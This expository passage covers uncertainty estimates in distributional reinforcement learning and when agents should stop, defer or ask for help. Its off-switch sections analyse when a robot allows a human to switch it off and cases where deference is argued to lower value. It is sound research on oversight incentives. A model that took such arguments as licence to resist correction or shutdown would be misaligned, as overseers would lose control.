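Their proof concerns an agent that already has the exact return distributions of two actions. One gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the other always gives 0.9. Posterior sampling would always choose the second action, because the agent has no uncertainty about the averages. If the agent instead samples from the return distributions, it draws a 1 for the first action half the time and chooses that action. Each such choice earns 0.4 less on average, so the agent loses about 2,000 in total reward over 10,000 choices. Mavrin's fading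 bonus would eventually stop these losses, but only by ending exploration everywhere.

The spread can also be too small. Suppose an agent has opened many doors and found a reward of 0 behind each. A single network may predict a return of 0 with no spread for a new kind of door that always gives 10. Training does not correct this prediction until the agent opens such a door.

Osband and colleagues found similar overconfidence even in an ensemble. They trained networks on eleven data points, ten with a target of 0 and the last with a target of 5. The networks fitted the points exactly and almost agreed everywhere else. When they trained each network on a different random sample of the data, the networks disagreed on the side near the 5 but still agreed on the other side, where every sample contained only zeros. So they added the fixed random priors that DEVOTE later refined.

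In other unfamiliar states, the predicted spread can be too large, as Clements and colleagues warned. The spread there depends on how the network generalizes, so its width does not reliably show how much the agent has learned about those states. Osband and colleagues add that using uncertainty about the average return in place of the spread is just as harmful, because that uncertainty is a poor guide for an agent meant to avoid variable returns.

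### The noisy television

Exploration based on prediction errors has a similar weakness. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents only for errors in their predictions of what would happen next. This was often enough for agents to learn useful behaviour, and one version scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. But an agent that could control a television in its maze could keep earning reward from the unpredictable images without making progress.

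*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes the noisy-TV problem as confusing aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty and notes that it can arise whether the television is already on or the agent switches it on.

A common remedy is to reward the agent for reducing its prediction error rather than for the error itself. If the images are pure noise, the error stays about the same and the agent gets no reward for watching. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed both kinds of reward in 1991, and *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compared them in a 30-by-30 grid. In half of the grid, each visit produces a new random image of 200 binary pixels. Guessing 0.5 for every pixel gives an error of 7.07, which no training can reduce, so everything the model can learn is in the other half. The model's average error was 7.11 when the agent was rewarded for prediction error, about the same as guessing, and 2.94 when it was rewarded for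 improvement.

The problem still affects widely used methods. In random network distillation, the agent trains one network to copy the output of another, fixed network with random weights, and uses the remaining error as a measure of novelty. Repeated observations therefore stop being novel, even in a noisy environment, but a television can keep showing images the agent has never seen. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent using this method spent two to four times as long in the television's room as one trained to reach a single goal. Adding the television lowered its success rate by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the single-goal agent.

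### Testing the spread as a measure of risk

The spread might still describe real risk once training is complete, even if it is a poor measure of ignorance. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues take this common view, writing that the variance of the learned distribution converges on what can reasonably be called aleatoric uncertainty.

Mavrin and colleagues tested this use in the driving simulator CARLA by choosing actions according to the 10% quantile of the return instead of the mean. The cautious agent drove on the wrong side of the road once every 4.55 km, compared with once every 1.35 km for the agent that used the mean, and it hit no static objects. But it hit other cars once every 0.70 km instead of every 1.53 km. Each agent drove about 100 km, so these rates imply that total collisions rose from about 98 to 152, although the average impact with cars fell by half. The researchers did not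 check whether the predicted quantiles matched the returns that followed.

Hari Prasad made that comparison in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, which audited 33 agents trained on simplified versions of Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix. Some agents used QR-DQN, some used C51, which learns probabilities at fixed return levels, and others used IQN, which takes a quantile level as input and outputs the corresponding return.

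The audit looked for states where an agent's predictions implied a trade-off between the two actions with the highest predicted means. If one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile, even a cautious agent has no reason to prefer the other. If neither is, the choice can depend on the agent's attitude to risk. Prasad measured the size of the trade-off by

excess = average gap between matching quantiles − difference between the means.

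For example, a guaranteed return of 5 and an equal chance of 0 or 10 have the same mean, but their quantiles differ by 5 on average, so the excess is 5. If all of one action's quantiles are 3 higher than the other's, the average gap and the difference in means are both 3, so the excess is 0.

For each agent, Prasad collected 2,000 states, ranked them by predicted excess and selected 49 from across the ranking. Prasad then restored each state from a saved copy of the game and tried each of the two actions 2,000 times, with the agent following its usual policy afterwards. Randomness in the games included objects appearing at random and a 10% chance of repeating the previous action. Prasad counted a predicted trade-off as refuted if it was larger than any value consistent with the observed returns at 95% confidence, and as confirmed if the observed excess was larger than sampling error alone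 would produce.

Two earlier versions of the audit gave convincing but wrong answers. In one, copying a game also copied its random-number generator, so every restart had the same outcome and all the predicted risk looked false. In the other, Prasad used only 200 restarts, and two thirds of the trade-offs passed a fixed threshold for confirmation, though all of them were sampling noise.

The table shows the percentage of predicted trade-offs that the final audit refuted among the top 2% of each agent's ranking.

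| Algorithm | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

The audit refuted 5–20% of the trade-offs in the rest of the ranking, partly because small trade-offs are harder to refute. After correcting for the number of tests, Prasad could not confirm a trade-off in any of the 1,617 states. Hidden information did not explain the result, since the refutation rate was about as high or higher in states where the agent could see nearly everything relevant.

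The clearest failures were in Breakout, in states where the agent could no longer reach the ball. All 2,000 restarts gave the same return for both actions, yet the agents predicted wide distributions, with an excess of up to 0.44. These states made up 20% of the QR-DQN agents' top-ranked states.

A test that confirms no trade-offs might be too weak to detect them, so Prasad also used a game with known risks. In a corridor of ten steps, the agent could take a certain reward of 0.5 or gamble on 0.5 ± g with equal probability. The agent could see g, which ranged from 0 to 2. The audit confirmed a trade-off in 143 of 147 states, and g was 0 in the other four. The correlation between predicted and observed excess was 0.92, compared with −0.11 to 0.08 in the three games. In a version with much smaller gambles, the audit confirmed 96–100% of the real trade-offs at every level, even when g was only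 0.05.

Distributional agents can therefore learn real risks when these are simple and visible. In the three games, they mostly predicted trade-offs where none of detectable size existed. This limits what the low correlations can show, because the agents had few real differences to rank. Prasad found that randomly reassigning an agent's predictions among the audited states raised the refutation rate only from 79% to 81%. But if hardly any state has a real trade-off, a large prediction will be wrong in almost any state. The audit is strong evidence of false alarms, but weaker evidence about whether agents could rank real risks in complex games.

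The false trade-offs persisted through training. In Breakout, QR-DQN's refutation rate was 81% after 500,000 steps and 83% after 3 million, while its score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. The largest predicted trade-offs grew during training in all 15 runs that Prasad checked, whereas a measure of ignorance would normally shrink as the agent gained experience. However, the audit compared the predictions with the environment's return distribution, not with a posterior over values. It also measured differences between actions, so errors that affected both actions equally did not count. It therefore does not show whether the spread for a single action contains useful information about ignorance.

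Prasad also audited two existing agents trained on full Atari games. In Breakout, the observed returns refuted all 14 of the largest predicted trade-offs. In Seaquest, the predicted trade-offs were so small that the audit could refute only 2 of 14. Both agents had trained without the random repetition of actions that the audit used, so the audit was not an independent test of whether they had learned the games' risks.

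### Acting on the predicted risk

A false trade-off matters only if it leads to a worse decision, so Prasad took the states at the top of each ranking where one action clearly had a better average over its worst 10% of returns. The table shows how often an agent would have picked that action if it chose by predicted CVaR or by predicted mean.

| Method | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
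| QR-DQN, predicted CVaR | 81% | 34% | 52% |
| QR-DQN, predicted mean | 44% | 63% | 48% |
| C51, predicted CVaR | 65% | 28% | 36% |
| C51, predicted mean | 71% | 56% | 57% |

Using QR-DQN's predicted CVaR instead of the mean reduced the average loss in CVaR from 1.36 to 0.20 in Breakout, but increased it from 0.30 to 0.65 in Seaquest, where it did worse than chance. IQN's predicted CVaR also helped in Breakout, but it was no better than chance in Seaquest and worse than the mean in Asterix. Each percentage is based on only 14 to 35 states, so the exact figures are uncertain. Prasad found no rule that a user could apply in advance to decide whether to trust the predictions.

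QR-DQN's recommendations in Breakout were good even though most of its largest predicted trade-offs were false, possibly because CVaR depends on the general level of returns as well as their spread. If one action is better at every quantile, it has both the higher mean and the higher CVaR. An agent that chooses it for its CVaR may be correcting an error in the predicted mean without having learned anything about a trade-off between risk and reward.

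### Attempts at repair

Prasad tried three changes that might have made the predictions more reliable. One was to train QR-DQN to choose actions by the average of their worst 25% of returns. The agents played well, but the audit still refuted 88–98% of the largest trade-offs and confirmed none. Using predicted risk during training does not by itself make the predictions accurate.

Averaging the quantiles of five networks, instead of using a single network, reduced the refutation rate from 95% to 81% in Breakout, from 100% to 98% in Seaquest and from 95% to 57% in Asterix. The audit also confirmed eight trade-offs in Breakout, but none in the other two games. Separately trained agents usually disagreed about where the trade-offs were. When one agent predicted a large trade-off, the others predicted a median of only 3.8% of its size. Disagreement between networks might therefore help identify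 false predictions, even though averaging did not remove most of them.

The third change was recalibration, which rescales the predictions to fit observed returns while preserving their order. It worked in the corridor game, where the recalibrated predictions identified 98–99% of the real trade-offs and the audit refuted none. But rescaling cannot add information that the predictions lack. In the three games, it lowered the refutation rate only by shrinking the largest predictions to 12–22% of their original size, and the predictions then identified no real trade-offs.

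The networks represented the correct distributions when Prasad trained them directly on observed returns. The errors appeared with all three output formats. Prasad attributes the errors to the training method the algorithms share, in which a network learns from its own predictions while the policy keeps changing.

### Risks too rare to appear

A learned return distribution can also leave out a rare, large loss because of how the agent stores it. Suppose an action returns 10 with a probability of 99.5% and −100 otherwise. The standard deviation of its return is 7.8. But if an agent represents the distribution by 51 equally weighted quantiles, as Prasad's QR-DQN agents did, the lowest quantile is at about the 1% level. All 51 quantiles are then 10, and the predicted spread is zero, even if the agent has learned every quantile exactly.

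Haußmann and Kandemir (2026), in *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this limit. A list of M equally weighted returns can represent probabilities only in multiples of 1/M, whatever training method produced it. Their alternative learns how the probability density of the return changes from point to point, then generates as many sample returns as the agent needs. In a test where a rare event had a 0.5% chance of occurring, it estimated that probability far more accurately than methods that stored 128 returns. But it smooths the distribution and has difficulty when returns take only a few distinct values.

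In simulated robot control, Haußmann and Kandemir found that their method predicted return distributions more accurately than the alternatives in three of four tasks, while earning similar returns. A cautious agent chooses using the differences between actions, and its estimates of those differences may still contain errors even when individual distributions are predicted more accurately.

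## When an agent should avoid, stop or ask for help

An agent that doubts its next action can choose a safer one, stop, or ask for help. The first two options use only what the agent already knows, while asking may let it learn something before it acts or let someone better placed make the decision.

Halting is an action with consequences. A warehouse robot that stops may lose only a few seconds, but a car that stops on a railway crossing may be in more danger than if it had kept moving. The agent therefore has to compare the returns from halting with those from its other actions. If it chooses only once, the overall distribution of each action's returns is enough, as in the one-shot argument for a single combined measure. The distinction between chance and ignorance matters when the agent could ask someone first.

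### The value of perfect advice

Suppose an agent that maximizes its expected return can consult an adviser who knows the true environment, M. Let Q_M(a) be the value of action a in that environment. Without advice, the agent takes the action with the highest average value over its posterior. With advice, it learns M and then takes the best action for M. The value of perfect advice is the difference between what the agent can expect in the two cases:

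E[max over a of Q_M(a)] − max over a of E[Q_M(a)].

The expected gain from advice is never negative, because the best action in each environment is at least as good as the action the agent would take without advice. It is zero if one action is best in every environment the agent considers possible. If asking reduces the agent's return, the agent should ask only when the expected gain is larger than that reduction. Dearden and colleagues used the same idea to decide which action to try, but calculated the gain from learning each action's value separately.

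In the ten-or-nothing gamble, continuing from s₁ is worth 9p. Suppose the agent can instead stop and receive a certain 4.5. Since p averages 1/2 under every belief in the earlier table, continuing is also worth 4.5 on average, and the agent expects 4.5 whichever it chooses. An adviser who knows p would tell it to continue if p is above 1/2 and to stop otherwise. The advice gains 9p − 4.5 in the first case and nothing in the second. Because the beliefs are symmetric around 1/2, the average gain is

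4.5 × E|p − 1/2|.

Under Beta(1, 1), p lies 1/4 away from 1/2 on average, so the advice is worth 1.13.

| Belief about p | Average return variance | Value uncertainty | Value of advice about p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(500, 500) | 20.23 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Beta(5, 5) | 18.41 | 1.84 | 0.55 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 13.50 | 6.75 | 1.13 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 0 | 20.25 | 2.25 |

The total predictive variance is 20.25 in every row. The value of advice rises with value uncertainty, but more slowly, because value uncertainty is a variance and so is in squared units of reward. From the first row to the last, value uncertainty grows about a thousandfold and the value of advice about fortyfold.

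Most advisers don't know p exactly. Suppose the adviser has only watched one earlier play of the same gamble. Under Beta(1, 1), a win would raise the agent's estimate of the value of continuing to 6 and a loss would lower it to 3, so hearing the result is worth 0.75. Under Beta(500, 500), it is worth about 0.002. If p can only be 0 or 1, one result reveals p, so hearing it is worth the full 2.25.

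### False alarms and missed alarms

If each question reduces the agent's return by 0.5, the agent should ask under the last three beliefs in the table but not under Beta(500, 500). An agent that asks whenever its return variance exceeds 10 would ask under the first three. It would ask when advice is worth only 0.06, which is a false alarm, and fail to ask when advice is worth 2.25. No other threshold on return variance would fix this, because in this example return variance falls as the value of advice rises. An agent that uses total variance would ask under every belief or under none. An agent that asks whenever its value uncertainty exceeds 1 would decide correctly in all four cases.

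False alarms from return variance can also continue indefinitely. If p is 1/2, the agent's average return variance approaches 20.25 as it gains experience, while the value of advice approaches zero, so the agent would keep asking for advice even after it had learned the answer.

Value uncertainty can cause false alarms too. If the agent has a Beta(1, 1) belief but can stop and receive a certain reward of 8, advice about p is worth only 0.06, because continuing is better only if p is above 8/9. This is about the same as for Beta(500, 500) in the table, although value uncertainty is more than 300 times as large. If stopping gives 9 or more, the advice is worth nothing, because no value of p would make continuing better.

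Advice can also be worthless when the values of two actions depend on the same unknown, p. If one action is worth 9p and another is worth 9p + 1, the agent may be very unsure of both values but certain that the second action is better. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, object for the same reason to asking whenever a state is unfamiliar. They add that in a familiar state, even a small remaining doubt may change which action looks best.

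An agent with an ensemble can estimate the value of advice directly. It averages each network's highest action value, then subtracts the highest of the actions' average values across the networks. If all the networks share a mistake, the estimate may be zero when the agent most needs advice. Random errors that differ between networks make the estimate too high.

The agent may also be able to find the answer itself. Suppose p is either 0 or 1 and the agent will make ten choices between continuing and stopping for 4.5. If it could not learn from its own results, advice at the start would be worth 22.5. But it can continue once without lowering its expected return and use the result for the other nine choices, so the advice is worth only 2.25. Advice is worth more if a failed trial would cause lasting damage.

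### Stopping without asking

Return variance may give a risk-averse agent good reason to stop. If its utility is the square root of its return, it values the ten-or-nothing gamble from the earlier example as highly as a certain 2.25. Suppose stopping now gives a return of 3. An agent that maximizes expected return would continue, since the gamble's expected return is 4.5. The risk-averse agent would stop, whichever of the beliefs it holds.

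Whether the cautious agent should ask first depends on its belief about p. It would continue only if it learned that p was above 0.58. Under Beta(500, 500), it considers this practically impossible, so it should stop without asking. If it instead believes that p is equally likely to be 0 or 1, there is an even chance that the adviser will say that continuing is certain to yield 9, so advice could change its decision. The earlier formula for the value of advice still applies, with expected utilities in place of values.

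Return variance can therefore be a good reason for an agent to stop, but asking for help because of it would often waste the adviser's time.

### Advisers who can see the outcome

Now suppose the adviser knows how the next play will turn out, rather than just p. The agent would continue only when the return will be 9, and would otherwise stop for 4.5. Its expected return would be 6.75, so the advice is worth 2.25 under every belief, even Beta(500, 500).

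Return variance can be a good reason to ask an adviser who has information about the particular case. For example, a driver who cannot see past a parked lorry may know exactly how often cars come from behind it. More statistics would not help, but a passer-by at the corner could say whether a car is coming now.

*When to ASK* (2026) describes an agent that consults a language model when its uncertainty is high, and high aleatoric uncertainty is one reason to do so. The argument is that world knowledge can help the agent choose between several valid paths or resolve conflicting cues. But the agent loses nothing by choosing at random between equally good paths. Advice on conflicting cues is valuable if the language model can identify the right one, because it then has information about the situation that the agent lacks. A language model that receives only the agent's observation cannot predict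 how a truly random event will turn out.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses similar reasoning to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot has an available action whose value to the person is U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to maximize the person's utility, but it is uncertain about U, which the person knows.

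A rational person lets the robot act only if U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The better of the other two options is worth max(E[U], 0). The difference is the value of perfect advice for a choice between two actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note the parallel with the theorem that information never has a negative expected value. They proved that waiting is never worse for the robot, and is strictly better if the robot believes the action could be either good or bad.

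The result depends on the person knowing something the robot does not. Suppose the action is to continue with the ten-or-nothing gamble, and switching off gives a return of 4.5. If the person knows p, waiting gains the amounts in the table above. If the person knows no more about p or the outcome than the robot does, waiting gains nothing, however variable the return is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that if the robot models the person's decision as a random event unrelated to U, it never expects waiting to be better than the best alternative.

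They then considered a person who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. The probability that this person lets the robot act is

π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. If the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's own best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. The first term makes up for this loss when the robot is unsure of U and the person's decisions respond strongly to it.

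For example, suppose μ is 1. If the person is perfectly rational, waiting gains 0.08 when σ is 1 and 0.76 when σ is 3. If β is 1, the person wrongly blocks an action worth 1 about 27% of the time, so waiting loses 0.13 when σ is 1 but still gains 0.60 when σ is 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

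A designer could make a robot defer more often by making it less certain of U than its evidence warrants. In simulations, this strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but reduced the value it produced, especially when it had many actions to choose from. An agent that overestimates its value uncertainty would face the same problem.

### When the human knows less

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, an assistant has code to delete a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. The payoff is 0 if the assistant doesn't run the code, and the table shows the payoff if it does.

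| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user has to decide without knowing whether the code is old or new. The user's best rule is then to approve only when the system is version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code at once and waits only when it has new code, which raises the average to 1.75. If they could share what they know, they would run the code only when it matched the system, for an average of 2.

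The assistant is unsure whether running old code will yield 3 or −1, and learning the version would be useful. Handing the decision to the user makes the outcome worse, because the user lacks the assistant's information. High uncertainty about value can therefore be a reason to ask a question without being a reason to give up the decision.

Garber and colleagues proved that if either the human or the AI knows everything relevant that the other knows, that one can safely make the whole decision. When each knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the human more information, or the AI less, can surprisingly make the AI defer less often when both act optimally. Their model covers a single decision and assumes a rational human and no penalty for getting the human's feedback.

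### Asking when networks disagree

Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested an agent that asks a demonstrator what to do when it is highly uncertain about the values of its actions. Its network had five output heads, each of which estimated every action's value. The agent calculated the variance between the heads' estimates for each action, and asked for advice if the average of these variances was above a fixed threshold.

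In one test, the agent had to cross a grid with holes. Whatever it did next to a hole, it had a 25% probability of falling in. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and falling gave −1. The agent could receive up to 700 steps of advice from an optimal demonstrator, but its heads' estimates soon became similar and it stopped asking before using them all. The risk of falling remained, so a trigger based on return variance could have kept the agent asking beside the holes.

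Da Silva and colleagues compared this agent with one that received advice at random times and one that used "importance advising", in which the demonstrator gives advice where its own estimates show the largest gap between the best and worst actions. This gap measures how much a bad choice would reduce the return, but not whether the learner already knows the right one. In the grid, importance advising earned about as much as asking on disagreement but used more advice. In the Atari game Pong, where the demonstrator was a trained agent, asking on disagreement did better than both alternatives and again used less advice.

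These results support using value uncertainty to decide when to ask for help during training, but the study did not include a trigger based on return variance. The agent's measure also counts disagreement about actions that no head ranks highest, and resolving that disagreement would not change what the agent does.

### Handing over to a more capable operator

A robot may need help even if it can predict exactly what will happen. In Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues' *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), a robot learns by imitating a human and can hand over control either when a state is unfamiliar or when it is likely to fail. It measures unfamiliarity by the variance in the actions that an ensemble of policies proposes. It measures risk as one minus its estimate of the discounted probability that it will reach the goal.

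Risk in this sense differs from return variance. If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a success probability of q gives a return variance of q(1 − q), which is largest when q is 1/2 and zero when failure is certain. A robot that has wedged a ring against the side of a peg may be certain to fail on its own, but a human operator could still free the ring. Handing over control is worthwhile whenever the human's expected return exceeds the robot's by more than the cost of the human's time, even if both expected returns are known exactly.

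Hoque and colleagues tested the method on a simulated task where a robot arm picks up a ring and threads it over a cylinder. The table compares the full method with versions that used only one trigger. The last column gives the number of human actions in successful training episodes.

| Triggers | Success without help | Success with help | Human actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity and risk | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 43.6 |
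| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 35.1 |
| Unfamiliarity only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 7.8 |

Both triggers seem to help, but the versions also received different amounts of teaching. The version with only the unfamiliarity trigger received less than a fifth as many human actions per episode as the full method, so it may have done worse partly because it had fewer examples to learn from. The version with only the risk trigger received nearly as much teaching as the full method, so the evidence that adding the unfamiliarity trigger helps is stronger.

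In a study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with the next best methods, and ThriftyDAgger interrupted people less often. These results show that a robot can use a person's time well by considering both how unfamiliar a situation is and how likely it is to fail when deciding whether to ask for help. They do not show whether also considering return variance would help.

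### Return variance and value uncertainty in driving

In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) gave a simulated car one limit for return variance and another for uncertainty about expected value. If either estimate reaches its limit, the car follows a predefined backup policy. The car estimates return variance by averaging each quantile over an ensemble of networks and taking the variance of those averages. It estimates uncertainty about expected value from the variance between the networks' mean returns.

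The two limits cover different dangers. When a car approaches an intersection with a blocked view, its estimate of the average return may be accurate, but the actual return still depends on whether a hidden vehicle is about to appear. When it meets a speeding driver after training only in normal traffic, its estimate of the average return may be unreliable. Hoel and colleagues found that their agent could trade risk against travel time by using the return distribution, and that uncertainty about expected value helped it detect situations it had not trained for.

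Using either variance is easier to justify here than when the agent asks for advice, because the backup policy acts cautiously and does not have to supply new information. But the limits do not account for how good the backup policy is, or whether a high variance comes from unusually good or bad returns. The two estimates also leave out how much the networks differ in the spread of returns they predict. In the earlier example with quantiles of (−1, +1) and (−3, +3), the estimates add up to 4, but the total variance is 5.

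In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of uncertainty to decide when a car should ask an expert for help during training. They measured variance only among the lower quantiles of returns for the action the car intended to take, so unusually good returns did not count. In their best version, they measured ignorance as the variance between networks' estimates of CVaR, averaged over actions. The car asked for help when either measure was high compared with its recent values.

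They tested the method at intersections without traffic lights in the driving simulator CARLA. The table gives success rates at two traffic densities. A density of 1.0 is the most traffic the simulated environment could hold. The agents could receive advice during up to half of training but had no access to the expert in the tests.

| Method | Success at density 0.75 | Success at density 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
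| No advice | 0.670 | 0.553 |
| Advice for one step at a time | 0.673 | 0.527 |
| Advice for five steps, then none for five | 0.735 | 0.607 |
| Advice in training and a stop rule in the tests | 0.761 | 0.672 |

Single steps of advice did not help, even though the car used the same two triggers. The improvement came from following the expert long enough to see a whole manoeuvre. The sizes of the differences are uncertain because there were only three training seeds and the standard deviations were about 0.03 to 0.07.

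The experiment does not show which kind of uncertainty was the better reason to ask for advice. Abouelazm and colleagues varied the length of advice, the advice budget and the measure of ignorance, but they did not test either kind of uncertainty as the only trigger. They also set the thresholds relative to recent uncertainty, so the car could keep asking late in training even if both uncertainties had become small.

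The expert was also an unusually good adviser because it was CARLA's own traffic controller, which has access to the road layout and the state of every vehicle. The car had only a camera, a laser scanner and its own motion data, so the expert could take into account hidden vehicles that were a matter of chance for the car. Asking because of return variance can be worthwhile here, just as advice from someone who can see the outcome of the gamble is always worth 2.25. An expert with only the car's view would be less helpful. The car may also have trouble learning from decisions that depended on vehicles it couldn't detect.

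The stop rule in the last row used only return variance. During the tests, the car braked to a halt whenever its variance estimate was higher than 90% of the values from a validation set. The success rate counts running out of time as a failure, so the improvement did not come simply from the car standing still. The average reward rose from 0.362 to 0.399 at the higher density but fell slightly at the lower density, from 0.590 to 0.571.

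This is the most direct evidence here that an agent can benefit from stopping because of predicted return variance, without receiving advice. Abouelazm and colleagues did not compare the rule with stopping equally often at random, or with stopping because of value uncertainty. The car used the same kind of quantile network as some of the agents in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*. Those agents' strongest predictions of risk were often false, so the car's rule may have worked without tracking real risk closely.

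### Referring a task to a stronger policy

The benefit of handing over a task depends on the helper as well as the agent. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) measures this benefit for simulated robots that use camera images to follow written instructions. Before starting a task, the robot could refer it to a "supervisor", a policy of the same design trained on more demonstrations.

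Keller and colleagues decided which tasks to refer by measuring how far the robot's first observation was from those in its training data, using the robot's internal representation. This measure needs only one trained policy and no record of successes or failures. They compared it with disagreement between two policies and with measures of the spread of a single policy's predictions. A score of 0 means a measure did no better than referring tasks at random, and 1 means it matched a perfect ranking made with hindsight.

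Their two distance measures scored 0.50 and 0.51, and the best measure of disagreement scored 0.48. The three measures based on a single policy's spread scored 0.29, −0.06 and −0.13. This fits the distinction between ignorance and chance, because the spread of one policy's predictions mostly reflects randomness. Keller and colleagues point out that a referral brings no expected gain when the same randomness affects both policies equally.

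However, ranking tasks by how many demonstrations of each the robot had seen scored 0.52. The successful measures had mainly reflected which tasks the robot had practised. When the researchers compared different starting positions within the same task, the best measure scored only 0.11. This was partly due to chance, because after ten rounds of extra training, 44% of the variance in success came from differences between repeated attempts from the same starting position, which no ranking made in advance could predict.

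The researchers then altered the robot's inputs and used a supervisor that had trained with the same alterations. Within tasks, the better distance measure now scored 0.46, and disagreement scored 0.40. The supervisor's advantage over the robot varied greatly between alterations. With the wrist camera blacked out, the supervisor succeeded in 50% of attempts and the robot in none. With heavily reworded instructions, the supervisor succeeded in 58% and the robot in 13%. But moving the main camera lowered both success rates about equally, and mild image noise lowered neither. When an object partly hid the target, the supervisor's success rate was 9 percentage points below the robot's.

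An unfamiliar input was therefore not always a good reason to hand over to the supervisor, because the robot might cope with it or the supervisor might fail too. These tests favoured referral in one respect, since the supervisor had prepared for the alterations it would meet, whereas a real helper may be as unprepared as the robot.

### Predicting what an answer would change

Shihab's team built an agent that estimates the value of advice before asking for it. The adviser is a language model that suggests an action and may be wrong. The agent predicts the possible answers and their probabilities, and works out what it would do after each. It averages the resulting values and subtracts the value of acting without advice. It asks only if the difference, minus a margin for error, is at least the penalty for asking. A separate check can reject the suggested action after the agent receives it.

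Shihab and colleagues tested the agent on two navigation tasks with two language models. In the task where the agent had to find a particular object, it improved the average return by about 0.03 over an agent that never asked, with 75 or 82 questions over 60 episodes, depending on the model. An agent that asked at every step used about 3,400 questions and did worse than the one that never asked, because the language model's mistakes kept overriding a policy that was improving. An agent that asked based on value uncertainty alone also did worse than the one that never asked. Its uncertainty was above the threshold in almost every state, so it asked nearly all the time.

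The gain came mainly from asking rarely, not from choosing the right moments. The researchers also tested agents that asked the same number of questions but chose when to ask in simpler ways. Agents that asked at random times did clearly worse with only one of the two language models, and agents that asked early in each episode did about as well with both. In the second task, advice made no measurable difference, but the agent still asked 59 to 65 questions.

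The agent that performed well used a margin for error based on earlier estimation errors, which did not fully guarantee that it would avoid wasteful questions. The margin that did guarantee this was so wide that the agent never asked any.
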